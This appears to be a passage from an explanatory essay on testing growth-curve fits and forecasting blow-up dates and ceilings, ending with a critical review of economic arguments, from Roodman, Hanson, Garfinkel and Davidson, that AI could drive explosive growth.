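A good fit means little until someone has tried other curves on the same data. Plotting the percentage growth rate against the size of the quantity helps distinguish the three curves used here. Exponential growth gives a level line. Simple hyperbolic growth, with $\varepsilon = 1$, gives a rising line that starts from zero. Logistic growth gives a falling line that reaches zero at the ceiling.

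World population grew by about 2.1% a year around 1970, when it stood at 3.7 billion, and by about 0.9% a year at 8.1 billion. This decline rules out both exponential and hyperbolic growth for the past half century. A forecaster who fits one curve to all the data since 1800 may miss the slowdown, because the long earlier acceleration dominates the fit.

Two related papers on population deal with the problem by reversing the usual procedure. *Global population* first transforms the data so that a valid growth law would give a straight line, and fits a formula only where the line is straight. It finds several breaks, including one around the fall of the Roman Empire. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* finds another around 1966. Choosing the period from the data is better than choosing it by eye, although estimating growth rates from ancient population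 figures magnifies the errors in them.

### Penalising extra parameters

A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit more closely, even if the extra ones capture only noise. Two standard scores charge for them. Write $p$ for the number of parameters, $n$ for the number of data points, and $L$ for the likelihood, which is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

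$$\text{AIC} = 2p - 2\ln L, \qquad \text{BIC} = p\ln n - 2\ln L.$$

Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. BIC has a larger penalty per parameter than AIC when there are eight or more data points. Both are useful only for comparing curves fitted to the same data on the same scale, so the scores for a fit to raw population and a fit to its logarithm are not directly comparable.

For normally distributed errors, $-2\ln L$ equals $n\ln(\text{RSS}/n)$ plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. If a fourth parameter reduces the RSS by 10% on 20 data points, AIC improves by 0.1, which is negligible, and BIC gets worse by 0.9. Going from three parameters to seven on the same data would have to reduce the RSS by 33% to improve AIC and by 45% to improve BIC.

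Johansen and Sornette's seven-parameter population curve, with its added wave, had about a quarter of the plain power law's error and would pass on either score. But both scores require independent data points, and the filled-in population figures described earlier are not independent. Twenty such points may contain no more information than eight or ten, and filling in figures can create just this kind of smooth wave.

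### Holding out the latest data

In a held-out test, the forecaster fits the curve to the earlier data and compares it with the rest. The forecaster should hold out the most recent years, because most points removed at random would have neighbours on both sides, and the curve would only have to fill gaps. Much larger errors on the held-out years than on the fitted years are a sign of failure.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six forecasting rules. One, from the economist William Nordhaus, predicted a technology's cost from both time and total past production. It fitted the existing data well but made large and inconsistent errors on later data, so the researchers dropped it. Time and total production usually rise together, so many different weightings of the two can fit the data equally well until one of them changes pace.

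Another way to test a fitted curve is to wait for new data. *Footprints to singularity* models population and technology as consuming two finite resources, the natural environment and human ignorance. It predicted with 80% confidence that world population would be between 7.0 and 7.5 billion in 2020, and that it would peak between 2018 and 2023 at no more than 7.6 billion. The 2020 figure was about 7.8 billion, and population was still growing in 2025. An 80% range should miss one time in five, so the first error alone would be weak evidence against the model. The missed peak is stronger evidence, because the peak and the collapse after it were the model's main predictions.

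### Refitting from successive end dates

A real hyperbola has one blow-up date, and adding newer data should move the estimate only a little. World population is easy to test with the straight-line plot of $1/N$ described earlier, because two population figures are enough to draw the line. If population was $N_1$ in year $t_1$ and $N_2$ in year $t_2$, then

$$t^* = t_2 + (t_2 - t_1)\,\frac{N_1}{N_2 - N_1}.$$

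| Period | Population at start and end (billions) | Blow-up date | Years left at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | 0.99, 1.65 | 2050 | 150 |
| 1900–1960 | 1.65, 3.02 | 2032 | 72 |
| 1960–1990 | 3.02, 5.3 | 2030 | 40 |
| 1990–2020 | 5.3, 7.8 | 2084 | 64 |

The middle two periods agree closely, and a forecaster in 1990 would have had good reason to be impressed. By 2020 there should have been ten years left, but there were 64, because the predicted date had moved from 2030 to 2084. A single line fitted from 1800 to 2020 gives 2052 and shows neither the earlier agreement nor the later shift.

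The formula also gives a date for any growing quantity, even one whose growth isn't hyperbolic. Something growing at a steady 2% a year, measured over 30-year periods, always appears to be 37 years from blowing up. Each year of new data makes the date a year later. A single fit gives a definite date, and only a second fit some years later will show that the date is meaningless.

Von Foerster and colleagues expected estimates of the blow-up date to improve as it approached. They remarked that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within about 300 years, and Napoleon to within about 30. These margins allow for noise around a single hyperbola running through all of history, but not for a change in the curve. Yakovenko's fit to the record from 3000 BC to 1700 gives a blow-up date of 3130, so even with perfect figures Charlemagne would probably have been wrong by about a thousand years.

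### Varying the uncertain figures

The difference between 2050 and 2032 in the table might be due only to inaccurate population figures. To find out, a forecaster can change each figure at random by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, recalculate the date, and repeat this several thousand times.

Suppose, as a rough guess, that the standard error (the typical size of an error) is 5% for 1800, 3% for 1900, and 1% from 1960 on. The middle 95% of the dates then run from 2015 to 2105 for the first period, 2023 to 2043 for the second, 2027 to 2032 for the third, and 2078 to 2090 for the last. The nineteenth-century figures are therefore compatible with nearly any date in the table. The jump after 1990 is far too large for counting errors to explain, so growth must have changed.

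The first range is also lopsided, extending 35 years before the central estimate and 55 years after it. Ranges for blow-up dates are typically lopsided in this way because a slightly flatter line takes much longer to reach zero. Reporting the date as "2050, give or take 45 years" gives about the right width but places the range too early.

The same method works for milestones. The last gap in Modis's list, from 1950 to 1995, implied a blow-up date of 2040. If the standard errors are eight years for the 1995 entry, the Internet, and five for the 1950 entry, the 95% range is about 33 years either side of that date. Simulation can also show what results to expect when the data contain no pattern, as the random lists did for the shared-axis artefact on Kurzweil's chart.

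### Reporting an interval

A forecaster should report a range for the blow-up date, and sometimes the range has no upper limit. The forecaster finds the range by fixing the date at one value after another, refitting the other parameters each time, and keeping every date for which the fit is not significantly worse than the best one. If the fit stays about as good as the best one however late the date is, the forecaster should report something like "after 2040, or never".

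The average of the possible blow-up dates can be useless in such cases. The blow-up is $1/(\varepsilon g)$ years away, where $g$ is the current growth rate. At 5% growth, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 puts it 40 years away and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 puts it 400 years away. If the data are consistent with values of $\varepsilon$ close to zero, they are also consistent with extremely long waits. Li and colleagues prove that the average wait is then infinite, even if the average includes only cases in which a blow-up is certain.

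Their illustration starts with a quantity that doubles about every four and a half months, with wide uncertainty about $\varepsilon$. Among the cases that blow up, half do so within 17.3 months, 15% take more than five years and 7.4% take more than ten. Doubling the length of a wait only halves the chance of exceeding it. They say that the numbers depend on their chosen range for $\varepsilon$ and are not forecasts, but for any hyperbola the median and a range are informative and the mean is not.

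None of this accounts for the chance that the curve is wrong, so the report should also give the spread between rival curves, which is often larger. Bellina and colleagues warn against using the parameters from their milestone fits for long-term prediction, because the continuous and stepwise versions of their model diverge as the blow-up date approaches.

### When the best date lies at the edge of the search

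Computers usually find the best blow-up date by trying many candidates. This can go wrong in a way that looks like success. Suppose the fitted curve is $k/(T-t)+c$, where $T$ is the blow-up date and $c$ a constant. Measuring time from the start of the data, the first term can be expanded as

$$\frac{k}{T-t} = \frac{k}{T} + \frac{k}{T^2}\,t + \frac{k}{T^3}\,t^2 + \dots$$

The second term on the right is a straight line. If $T$ increases and $k$ grows in proportion to $T^2$, the slope of that line stays the same while the curved terms after it shrink. A hyperbola with a very distant blow-up date is therefore almost a straight line. Over ten years of data, a hyperbola with a blow-up date 1,000 years away differs from a straight line by only about 0.25% of the total rise.

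When the data have no upward bend, moving the date further away always improves the fit a little, so the search returns the latest date in its range. If the range ends at 2100, the result will be 2100, and someone may publish that as a finding. Exponential data cause the same problem when the exponent is adjustable, because $(1-t/T)^{-gT}$ approaches $e^{gt}$ as $T$ grows.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a satirical blog post from February 2026, fits a hyperbola to five series related to AI. The fit to all five together had its best date at infinity, so the result was just the end of the search range. When each series was fitted separately, only the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI had a finite best date, in 2034. Without that series, the date returned to the end of the search range. One of the other series had only two data points, and the curve had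 two adjustable numbers besides the date, so every date fitted it perfectly.

The post concludes, half seriously, that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement is accelerating. Even as a joke, this goes too far, because one of the post's series is the logarithm of the amount of AI output a dollar buys, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth.

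A forecaster can easily test a fitted date by extending the search range to see whether the date moves with it, or by plotting the quality of the fit against the date to check that it has a peak.

### Fitting a ceiling

Logistic curves have the same weakness, except that they predict a ceiling instead of a date. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how the biologist Raymond Pearl and others assumed that human populations always grow logistically, although their data didn't fit a logistic curve. They predicted one ceiling after another, and world population passed each without slowing. Pearl estimated a ceiling of about 2 billion in the 1920s and about 2.6 billion in 1936, and world population had passed both by the early 1950s.

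Pearl was working before growth had begun to slow, when the data contain little information about its ceiling. A forecaster who waits for the slowdown can still be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted a logistic curve to Internet use in the United States and put the ceiling near 72% of the population, but use later passed 90%.

His fit was not careless. For a logistic curve, three equally spaced values are enough to calculate the ceiling. If $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the reciprocals of the three values, then

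$$\frac{1}{K} = \frac{u_0u_2 - u_1^2}{u_0 + u_2 - 2u_1}.$$

About 16% of Americans used the Internet in 1996, 43% in 2000 and 65% in 2004. A growth curve fitted to these figures has a ceiling of 75%, close to Modis's. If the last figure is off by up to three percentage points either way, the ceiling could be anywhere from 69% to 81%. Allowing for errors in the data would have widened the forecast range, but the range still wouldn't have reached 90%.

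The curve correctly described people coming online as they usually did around 2000, mostly with a home computer. Smartphones and cheaper connections then brought in people who would never have bought a computer to get online. This raised the ceiling, which a logistic fit treats as constant. Refitting the curve every few years would have revealed the change, which could not have been detected in the data up to 2004.

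The current slowdown in world population growth gives a somewhat more stable estimate. Extending the line along which growth rates have fallen since 1970 gives a ceiling of about 11.4 billion people, and changing today's growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point moves the ceiling to 10.8 or 12.1 billion. That range is narrow for this kind of forecast, but the estimate assumes that birth rates will fall enough to keep growth on the same line.

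### What large tests of technology trends found

One successful forecast may be luck, so it helps to test a method on many series. Tsai and colleagues searched the literature on quantitative trend extrapolation and got 5,498 results, but only 25 studies met their criteria. They also report that the field has no generally accepted best method.

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. Each technology had between 10 and 39 years of data. For each past year, they fitted their forecasting rules to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened, a procedure called hindcasting.

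| Rule | What determines cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time, with cost falling by a constant percentage a year |
| Wright | Total production to date |
| Lagged Wright | Total production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and current production |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production |

Wright's rule gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. Goddard's did worse over short periods, and the rule of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse over long ones, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to its extra parameter. But errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

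The two leading rules are hard to separate, even though Moore's makes progress depend on time and Wright's makes it depend on experience. If cost is proportional to $x^{-w}$, where $x$ is total production, and production grows as $e^{gt}$, then cost is proportional to $e^{-wgt}$, which is Moore's rule with cost falling at the rate $wg$. Production did grow roughly exponentially for nearly all the technologies, so *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when one rule predicts too high a cost, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. A forecaster who gets the same answer from both rules has hardly any more evidence than from one.

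Errors grew quickly with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured them in powers of ten and found that the square root of the error rose linearly, by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of five.

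Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, most of them from the same database, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They fitted the random-walk model to only six years of data at a time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. For this model, the average squared error should grow in proportion to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m},$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the forecast in years and $m$ is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from having the wrong slope, an error that gets worse every year and dominates once the forecast is longer than the history behind it.

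When forecasts are based on five yearly changes, the typical error of a 20-year forecast is about nine times that of a one-year forecast. Using twenty changes instead of five reduces the 20-year error by a bit more than a third. The real errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match the real errors by assuming that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another.

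Their forecast for solar panels used 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when panels cost 82 cents per watt. Prices had been falling by about 10% a year, and at that rate they would reach about 15 cents by 2030. The 95% range for 2030 runs from roughly 2 cents to $1.10, with about a 5% chance that panels would cost more than in 2013. The range is wide, but it is based on the record of how often such trends have failed, a basis most forecasts lack.

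They also found that the fastest trends were the least steady. As a rule of thumb, the typical yearly shock was about three-quarters of the yearly improvement, plus two percentage points. A forecast for a technology whose cost halves every couple of years therefore needs much wider error bars than a forecast for one that improves by 3% a year.

The results are good evidence for extrapolating falling costs over a decade or two, but Farmer and Lafond used hindsight to select the technologies. They dropped the 13 that showed no clear improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive and which a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known to leave out. They report that their basic results hold when they remove various parts of the data, but a test that included those 13 from the start would be closer to a real forecaster's position.

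Neither team tested a curve with a blow-up date. Farmer and Lafond mention studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for about fifty years or less.

### How many improvements it takes to detect acceleration

Even with perfect data, acceleration takes time to show. Li and colleagues calculate how long in a simple case. Improvements arrive one at a time, at random moments. Either they arrive at a constant average rate, or each one raises the rate by the same factor $e^{\ell}$. An observer sees the first $n$ improvements and must then decide which is true. For small $\ell$, the number needed is approximately

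$$n \approx (12z^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3},$$

where $z$ depends on how often the observer is willing to be wrong. For a 5% chance of error either way, $z = 1.645$.

The formula comes from adding up the evidence from successive waiting times. After $k$ improvements, the logarithm of the rate has risen by $k\ell$, and the next waiting time provides evidence proportional to $(k\ell)^2$. Over $n$ improvements, these squares add up to about $S = \ell^2n^3/3$. The observer's best statistic, the log-likelihood ratio, averages $-S/2$ if the rate is constant and $+S/2$ if it is rising, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{S}$ in both cases. To keep both errors at the chosen level, $S/2$ must equal $z\sqrt{S}$, so $S = 4z^2$. Solving for $n$ gives the formula.

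With $\ell = 0.037$, each improvement makes later ones arrive just under 4% faster, and the formula gives about 29 improvements. The exact number is 30, by which time the rate has tripled. The table gives Li and colleagues' exact results for improvements of different sizes, with $\varepsilon = 0.39$.

| Size of each improvement | $\ell$ | Improvements needed | Expected time left, as a share of the original wait |
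|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0039 | 130 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.037 | 30 | 33% |
| 100% (doubling) | 0.270 | 9 | 9% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 0.898 | 5 | 1% |

An observer gets much more warning when progress comes in many small steps. If it comes in a few large ones, most of the expected time has passed before there is enough evidence to be confident.

These results are close to the best possible, because the assumptions favour the observer. All improvements are the same size, and the waits between them are independent. The observer sees every improvement and knows exactly when it happened. The observer also knows the starting rate, how large $\ell$ would be if there were acceleration, and that any acceleration began with the first improvement. The observer decides only once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance. Someone who checks again after each improvement will have more false alarms unless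 they use a stricter standard.

If the starting rate is unknown, Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements as when it is known, or about 45 in the example. If $\ell$ is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a very slight acceleration looks the same as no acceleration.

The milestone lists would pass this test easily, but the test assumes that the observer records every improvement of a given size, and no compiler of such a list has been able to do that. The gaps in the lists shrink by about half each time, which corresponds to an $\ell$ of about 0.69. At that value the formula requires only four or five entries, and Modis's list has 28.

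## From long-run economic growth to transformative AI

The best-known economic argument for an AI-driven speed-up rests on gross world product, the estimated value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Unlike a list of milestones, this quantity comes with a theory of why it should accelerate. The argument has four premises:

1. World output has grown faster and faster over thousands of years.
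2. The cause was a loop in which output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output.
3. The loop weakened when richer people began having fewer children.
4. AI that can do research would restore the loop, because output could then buy more researchers directly.

AI with that effect would count as transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society or the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The first premise is about the shape of a curve, while the other three are claims about causes.

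### How output can feed on itself

For most of history, as in Kremer's population model, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, who in turn improved technology further. *WEEK 2*, DeLong's (2026) outline for an economic history course, describes better technology between 5000 BC and AD 1500 as "leading to more people, not good and not better lives".

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman uses a small example to show why ideas make such a difference. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double the labour, capital and skills. This is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. If technology never changes, output keeps doubling every generation, which is exponential growth.

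If research also doubles technology, the economy has twice the inputs and gets twice as much from each, so output quadruples. Reinvestment also quadruples, which raises technology and every other input from 2 units to 6, and output to 36. A generation later, output is 1,764. Over the three generations, output grows by factors of 4, 9 and 49.

Standard growth models avoid this result by assumption. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Solow let technology and population grow at fixed rates set outside his model, and the modelled economy settled into steady growth. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) shows that steady growth almost never occurs if output feeds back into every input. Solow's assumption does match the modern record, in which American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. A forecaster will therefore expect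 steady growth after looking at two centuries of data but acceleration after looking at a hundred. Fisher and Severini list this choice of time frame among the non-technical assumptions that divide people over the future of AI.

### Roodman's fit to world output

Roodman's main data series begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), or $1.6 billion in total. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. For early dates with a population estimate but no income estimate, he assumed that income per person had risen and fallen with population. His series therefore shows average income falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think the Black Death left surviving Europeans better off. Because income changed so little before 1800, the early part of the series mostly reflects changes in population.

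His equation adds two terms to the hyperbolic one:

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = sY^{\varepsilon} + \delta + \text{random shock}.$$

Here $Y$ is output, and $\delta$ covers steady losses such as worn-out equipment and forgotten skills. The shocks arrive continuously and their effects last. A plague, for example, shrinks the economy, and a smaller economy grows more slowly, so the plague delays all later growth. Roodman used the equation to simulate thousands of alternative histories starting in 10,000 BC. In one of the twenty he plotted, output goes to infinity by 3000 BC, and in others it hasn't done so by AD 5000.

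Roodman's preferred estimate of $\varepsilon$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, ignoring $\delta$, doubling output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Starting from output in 2019, the median blow-up date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The fitted equation gives a chance of only about 1 in $10^{69}$ that output never blows up, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make a blow-up possible but not inevitable. The date range and this probability both assume that the equation is correct.

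The ancient data hardly affect the median blow-up date, which is 2047 for the full series. When Roodman multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, the median moved to 2043. Dividing by the same factors moved it to 2050. Recent data matter much more. With the series cut off in 2000, the median was 2031, so 19 more years of data made the date 16 years later. The blow-up was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. As the refits of world population showed, a blow-up date that keeps receding suggests that growth no longer follows the curve.

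Roodman ran a stricter test by fitting the equation only to the data before a given year, simulating forward, and comparing the simulations with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, while all four figures since 1990 were low. Growth sped up more in the nineteenth century than earlier history implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

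Recent growth has fallen well short of a hyperbolic path. A plain hyperbola with $\varepsilon = 0.55$ and a blow-up in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, more than twice the actual rate. It also implies that output in 2025 would be about 55% above its 2019 level. Real output rose by roughly a fifth over that period, including the effects of the pandemic.

The equation does even worse on living standards. When Roodman fitted it to income per person, for the world and then for France, income in the typical simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC.

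### The slowdown after 1960

*Hyperbolic growth*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists how long each doubling of world output took. If $\varepsilon = 1$, the time left before output becomes infinite equals the length of the doubling that just finished, so each doubling implies a date for this blow-up.

| Doubling ends | Years it took | Implied blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 2000 |
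| 1570 | 600 | 2170 |
| 1765 | 200 | 1965 |
| 1860 | 100 | 1960 |
| 1900 | 40 | 1940 |
| 1940 | 40 | 1980 |
| 1960 | 20 | 1980 |
| 1975 | 15 | 1990 |
| 1995 | 20 | 2015 |

By Roodman's figures, output doubled again between 2000 and 2019, which implies 2038. The date has moved later after almost every doubling since 1900.

The blogger Scott Alexander plotted doubling times of this kind in a post titled *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. His graph shows the time the economy took to double from a given year against the number of years before 2020, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points head down toward the early twenty-first century until about 1960 and then level off. Alexander writes that an Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian with the same data would have predicted a blow-up in the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two. The table broadly supports him,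 but that margin would have made the prediction little use to a Victorian, who lived only a century or two before the predicted date.

As on Kurzweil's milestone chart, the choice of axes makes the points fall toward the present. Alexander says the pattern looks similar with the size of the economy on the horizontal axis, which removes this problem. The axes can't explain the levelling-off, because they make the points fall.

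He attributes the levelling-off to slower population growth. Once couples chose to have fewer children than they could afford, a richer world no longer produced proportionally more potential inventors. He notes that "tractors can't invent things", so machines replaced some of the missing labour but not the missing inventors.

The timing fits this explanation only loosely. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same rate. Alexander argues that a rising share of people became researchers while discoveries became harder to make, and that these two changes roughly offset each other. Part of the break around 1960 also has a simpler cause. Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding after World War II and adopting existing technology, which kept world growth unusually high until the early 1970s.

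### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divides the same history into periods of exponential growth, fitting three of them to world output since 2 million BC.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
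| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this account, a new way of producing things grows at its own steady rate inside the old economy, and its effect on total growth goes unnoticed until it is large. A sector that doubles every two years adds 0.04 percentage points to overall growth when it makes up a thousandth of the economy, and about 4 points when it makes up a tenth. Hanson's example of an early sign is the number of scientific journals, which doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

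Hanson's curve had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004. His curve has eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has three. The improvement is large enough to justify the extra parameters if his 54 data points are independent, but many of the older figures are reconstructions.

Each growth mode grew well over a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump is of similar size, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate. His December 2000 revision shortened the doubling time to days.

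The precision depends on how Hanson combined the modes. He also tried adding four exponentials together, which fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, but gives a next doubling time of between two and a half weeks and four years. This simple sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162 as possible dates for the start of the next mode, while the version he prefers gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when he was writing.

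There are also very few jumps to learn from, only three in Hanson's preferred version. For one of them, he compares the growth of the early human population with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. He acknowledges that brain size isn't obviously a measure of output.

He also warns anyone extrapolating from a booming industry that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down once the size of the rest of the economy limits them. New growth modes are the very rare exceptions.

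### Was the Industrial Revolution an event or a process?

Hanson treats the Industrial Revolution as a change from one growth rate to another. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits a single hyperbola to world output from AD 1000 to 1955 and concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth. Alexander, following Christiano, suggests that people began to use growth differently. Technology began to improve faster than people could multiply, so the gains went into higher incomes instead of larger populations.

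In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output in Britain, the first country to industrialize, grew by about 2% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 3% from 1801 to 1831, which looked like a sudden take-off. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later cut these rates to about 1.4% and 1.9%. The earlier estimates had given too much weight to cotton and iron, which had grown very fast but made up a small part of the economy.

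On the revised figures, British growth rose from about 0.7% a year in the first six decades of the eighteenth century to 1.9% in the first three decades of the nineteenth. Between the midpoints of those periods, output grew about two and a half times and the growth rate nearly tripled. A smooth hyperbola with $\varepsilon = 1$ would give about the same increase in the growth rate. With Roodman's 0.55, the growth rate would have risen by only about two-thirds. The comparison is sensitive to its starting point, because growth dipped to about 0.6% between 1760 and 1780. Measured from that period, the growth rate tripled while output didn't quite double, which looks more like a break. The British data are therefore compatible with a single accelerating process, but they don't rule out a change of regime spread over two or three generations.

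Whether to treat the shift to industry as an event also depends on what comes before and after it. If it lasted from 1760 to 1830, those 70 years are about 1% of the time since farming took over in Hanson's table, so a single date is good enough. If AI started a new growth mode in 2030, the same 70 years would be about a quarter of the 270 years since 1760. Worldwide, the shift took much longer, since China industrialized mainly after 1980. Hanson's preferred fit has industry overtaking the older economy only in 2020. On that reading, a new mode in this century would begin before the last transition had fully ended.

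The evidence available to a forecaster depends on whether the Industrial Revolution was a break or one stretch of a continuous acceleration. If it was a break, there have been only two transitions in human history, to farming and to industry, which are too few to estimate the timing of a third. If it was part of a continuous acceleration, the whole record counts as evidence and fitting a hyperbola is defensible, but that record includes the decades since 1960, which fit the hyperbola badly.

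### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020) questions whether the record shows a continuous acceleration. Garfinkel tested and rejected the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. He thinks the early figures are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. He also takes radiocarbon studies to suggest that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions. He thinks Kremer's regressions show only that population growth had increased, which was already well known.

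Estimates of early growth rates depend heavily on uncertain population data. A standard source, which Roodman also used, gives a world population of 170 million in AD 1 and 265 million in AD 1000, which implies growth of 0.04% a year. If the true figure for AD 1 was half as large, growth was 0.11% a year, and if it was twice as large, the population shrank. Roodman puts the uncertainty in the AD 1 figure at 75% either way. Growth was clearly far faster in 1900 than in the Stone Age, but it could have followed many different paths in between.

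Garfinkel considers several ways to describe long-run economic growth as a series of eras. The neatest is Hanson's, in which growth was exponential within each of three eras. Growth might also have slowed during each era until a breakthrough sped it up again, producing three S-curves. The alternative Garfinkel finds most likely is that growth within each era was too irregular for any simple formula to describe, with a rough upper limit on how fast it could go.

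Roodman objected in the comments that Garfinkel had tested only $\varepsilon = 1$, when any value above zero produces a blow-up. He is right, but his own estimate of 0.55 comes from much the same ancient figures. He also pointed out that few people in the debate say how the errors in their data should behave, and that unless they do, any curve can be said to fit. He noted that Kremer had at least checked his errors.

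On the main question, Roodman conceded it was quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes might all be over. But he added that episodes don't rule out a singularity, because a series of exponential growth modes can also produce runaway growth if each is a hundred times faster than the last and arrives sooner. *A note on historical economic growth* likewise leaves open whether an even faster mode will follow, even if past growth came in separate stages.

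Another commenter thought only farming had an obvious reason to cause a sharp break, because the food people grow adds to the food they find and eventually exceeds it. There are too many competing stories about the last 10,000 years. The commenter accepted Garfinkel's basic point about the data before the Industrial Revolution.

### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At 30% a year, output would double in 2.6 years, compared with 23 years at 3%. Davidson judged such growth plausible but far from certain.

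Davidson uses the fall in birth rates to explain why growth has been steady for the past 150 years after a long acceleration. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output led to more labour, capital and technology, which raised output further. Then more output stopped leading to more labour. In a related post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that in the most plausible models, ideas become harder to find. Steady growth in those models requires an exponentially growing population, so it is unsurprising that growth hasn't accelerated since 1880. In the same models, growth accelerates if more output again leads to more people.

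AI could replace those people. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a summary of Davidson's report by the organization that commissioned it, describes a loop in which capital produces output and output buys more capital. Today the loop is weak because a new machine needs someone to work with it. If machines could do every job, twice as many machines would produce twice the output. That alone would give steady exponential growth, possibly at a high rate. Growth would accelerate only if the machines also kept improving, for instance because some of them did research.

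Davidson also argues that it would be overconfident to rule out another large change in growth rates, because they have changed greatly in the past and no explanation is fully trusted. This is a fair argument against assigning a probability near zero, but it doesn't indicate when the change would come, and it applies equally to a lasting slowdown.

### Bottlenecks and the time it takes to build

Many economists doubt that automating most jobs would be enough. If a research project takes ten days and AI eliminates nine of them, research becomes ten times faster but then stops speeding up, because the remaining work still takes a day. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a recent paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, calls such steps weak links. In their model, automating both production and research accelerates growth, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060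 than it would have been without the acceleration.

Daron Acemoglu reached an even lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimated that AI would take over or assist with about 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut costs in those tasks by around 15%. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. His estimate relies on outdated judgements from 2023 about what AI could do, and it leaves out AI's effect on the pace of research. It is therefore a poor guide to a world in which the fourth premise is true.

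Physical capital is a further obstacle. The world's buildings and equipment are worth roughly three years of output, about 5% of them wear out each year, and the world invests about a quarter of what it produces. At these rates, the stock grows by a little over 3% a year. If people invested everything they produced, it would grow by only about 28% a year, still short of Davidson's threshold. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that pay for themselves much faster than today's do. Software that replaces office work might do so, since it can run on many computers as soon as the computers exist, but factories and power stations would have to become far quicker and cheaper to build.

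### What the curve supports and what the mechanism supports

Growth rates have changed by large factors at least twice in the long-run record, which is a good reason not to treat 3% a year as a law of nature. The record doesn't provide a reliable date, since the fitted date has kept moving later, and it doesn't identify a cause. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) produces the same long flat stretch and sudden rise from a model in which people make new goods by combining old ones, with no role for population. It also notes that a more ordinary model would work as well if outside factors had raised the rate of invention over a century or two.

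The proposed mechanism doesn't depend on the ancient data, because whether AI would restore the loop depends on how research and production work now. In Roodman's equations, the answer depends partly on $\phi$, a number for how the difficulty of finding ideas changes as technology advances. If $\phi = -1$, each doubling of technology halves the further progress that a given amount of output produces. From American data for 1930 to 2015, Roodman estimates $\phi$ at about $-3$, so each doubling cuts that progress to an eighth.

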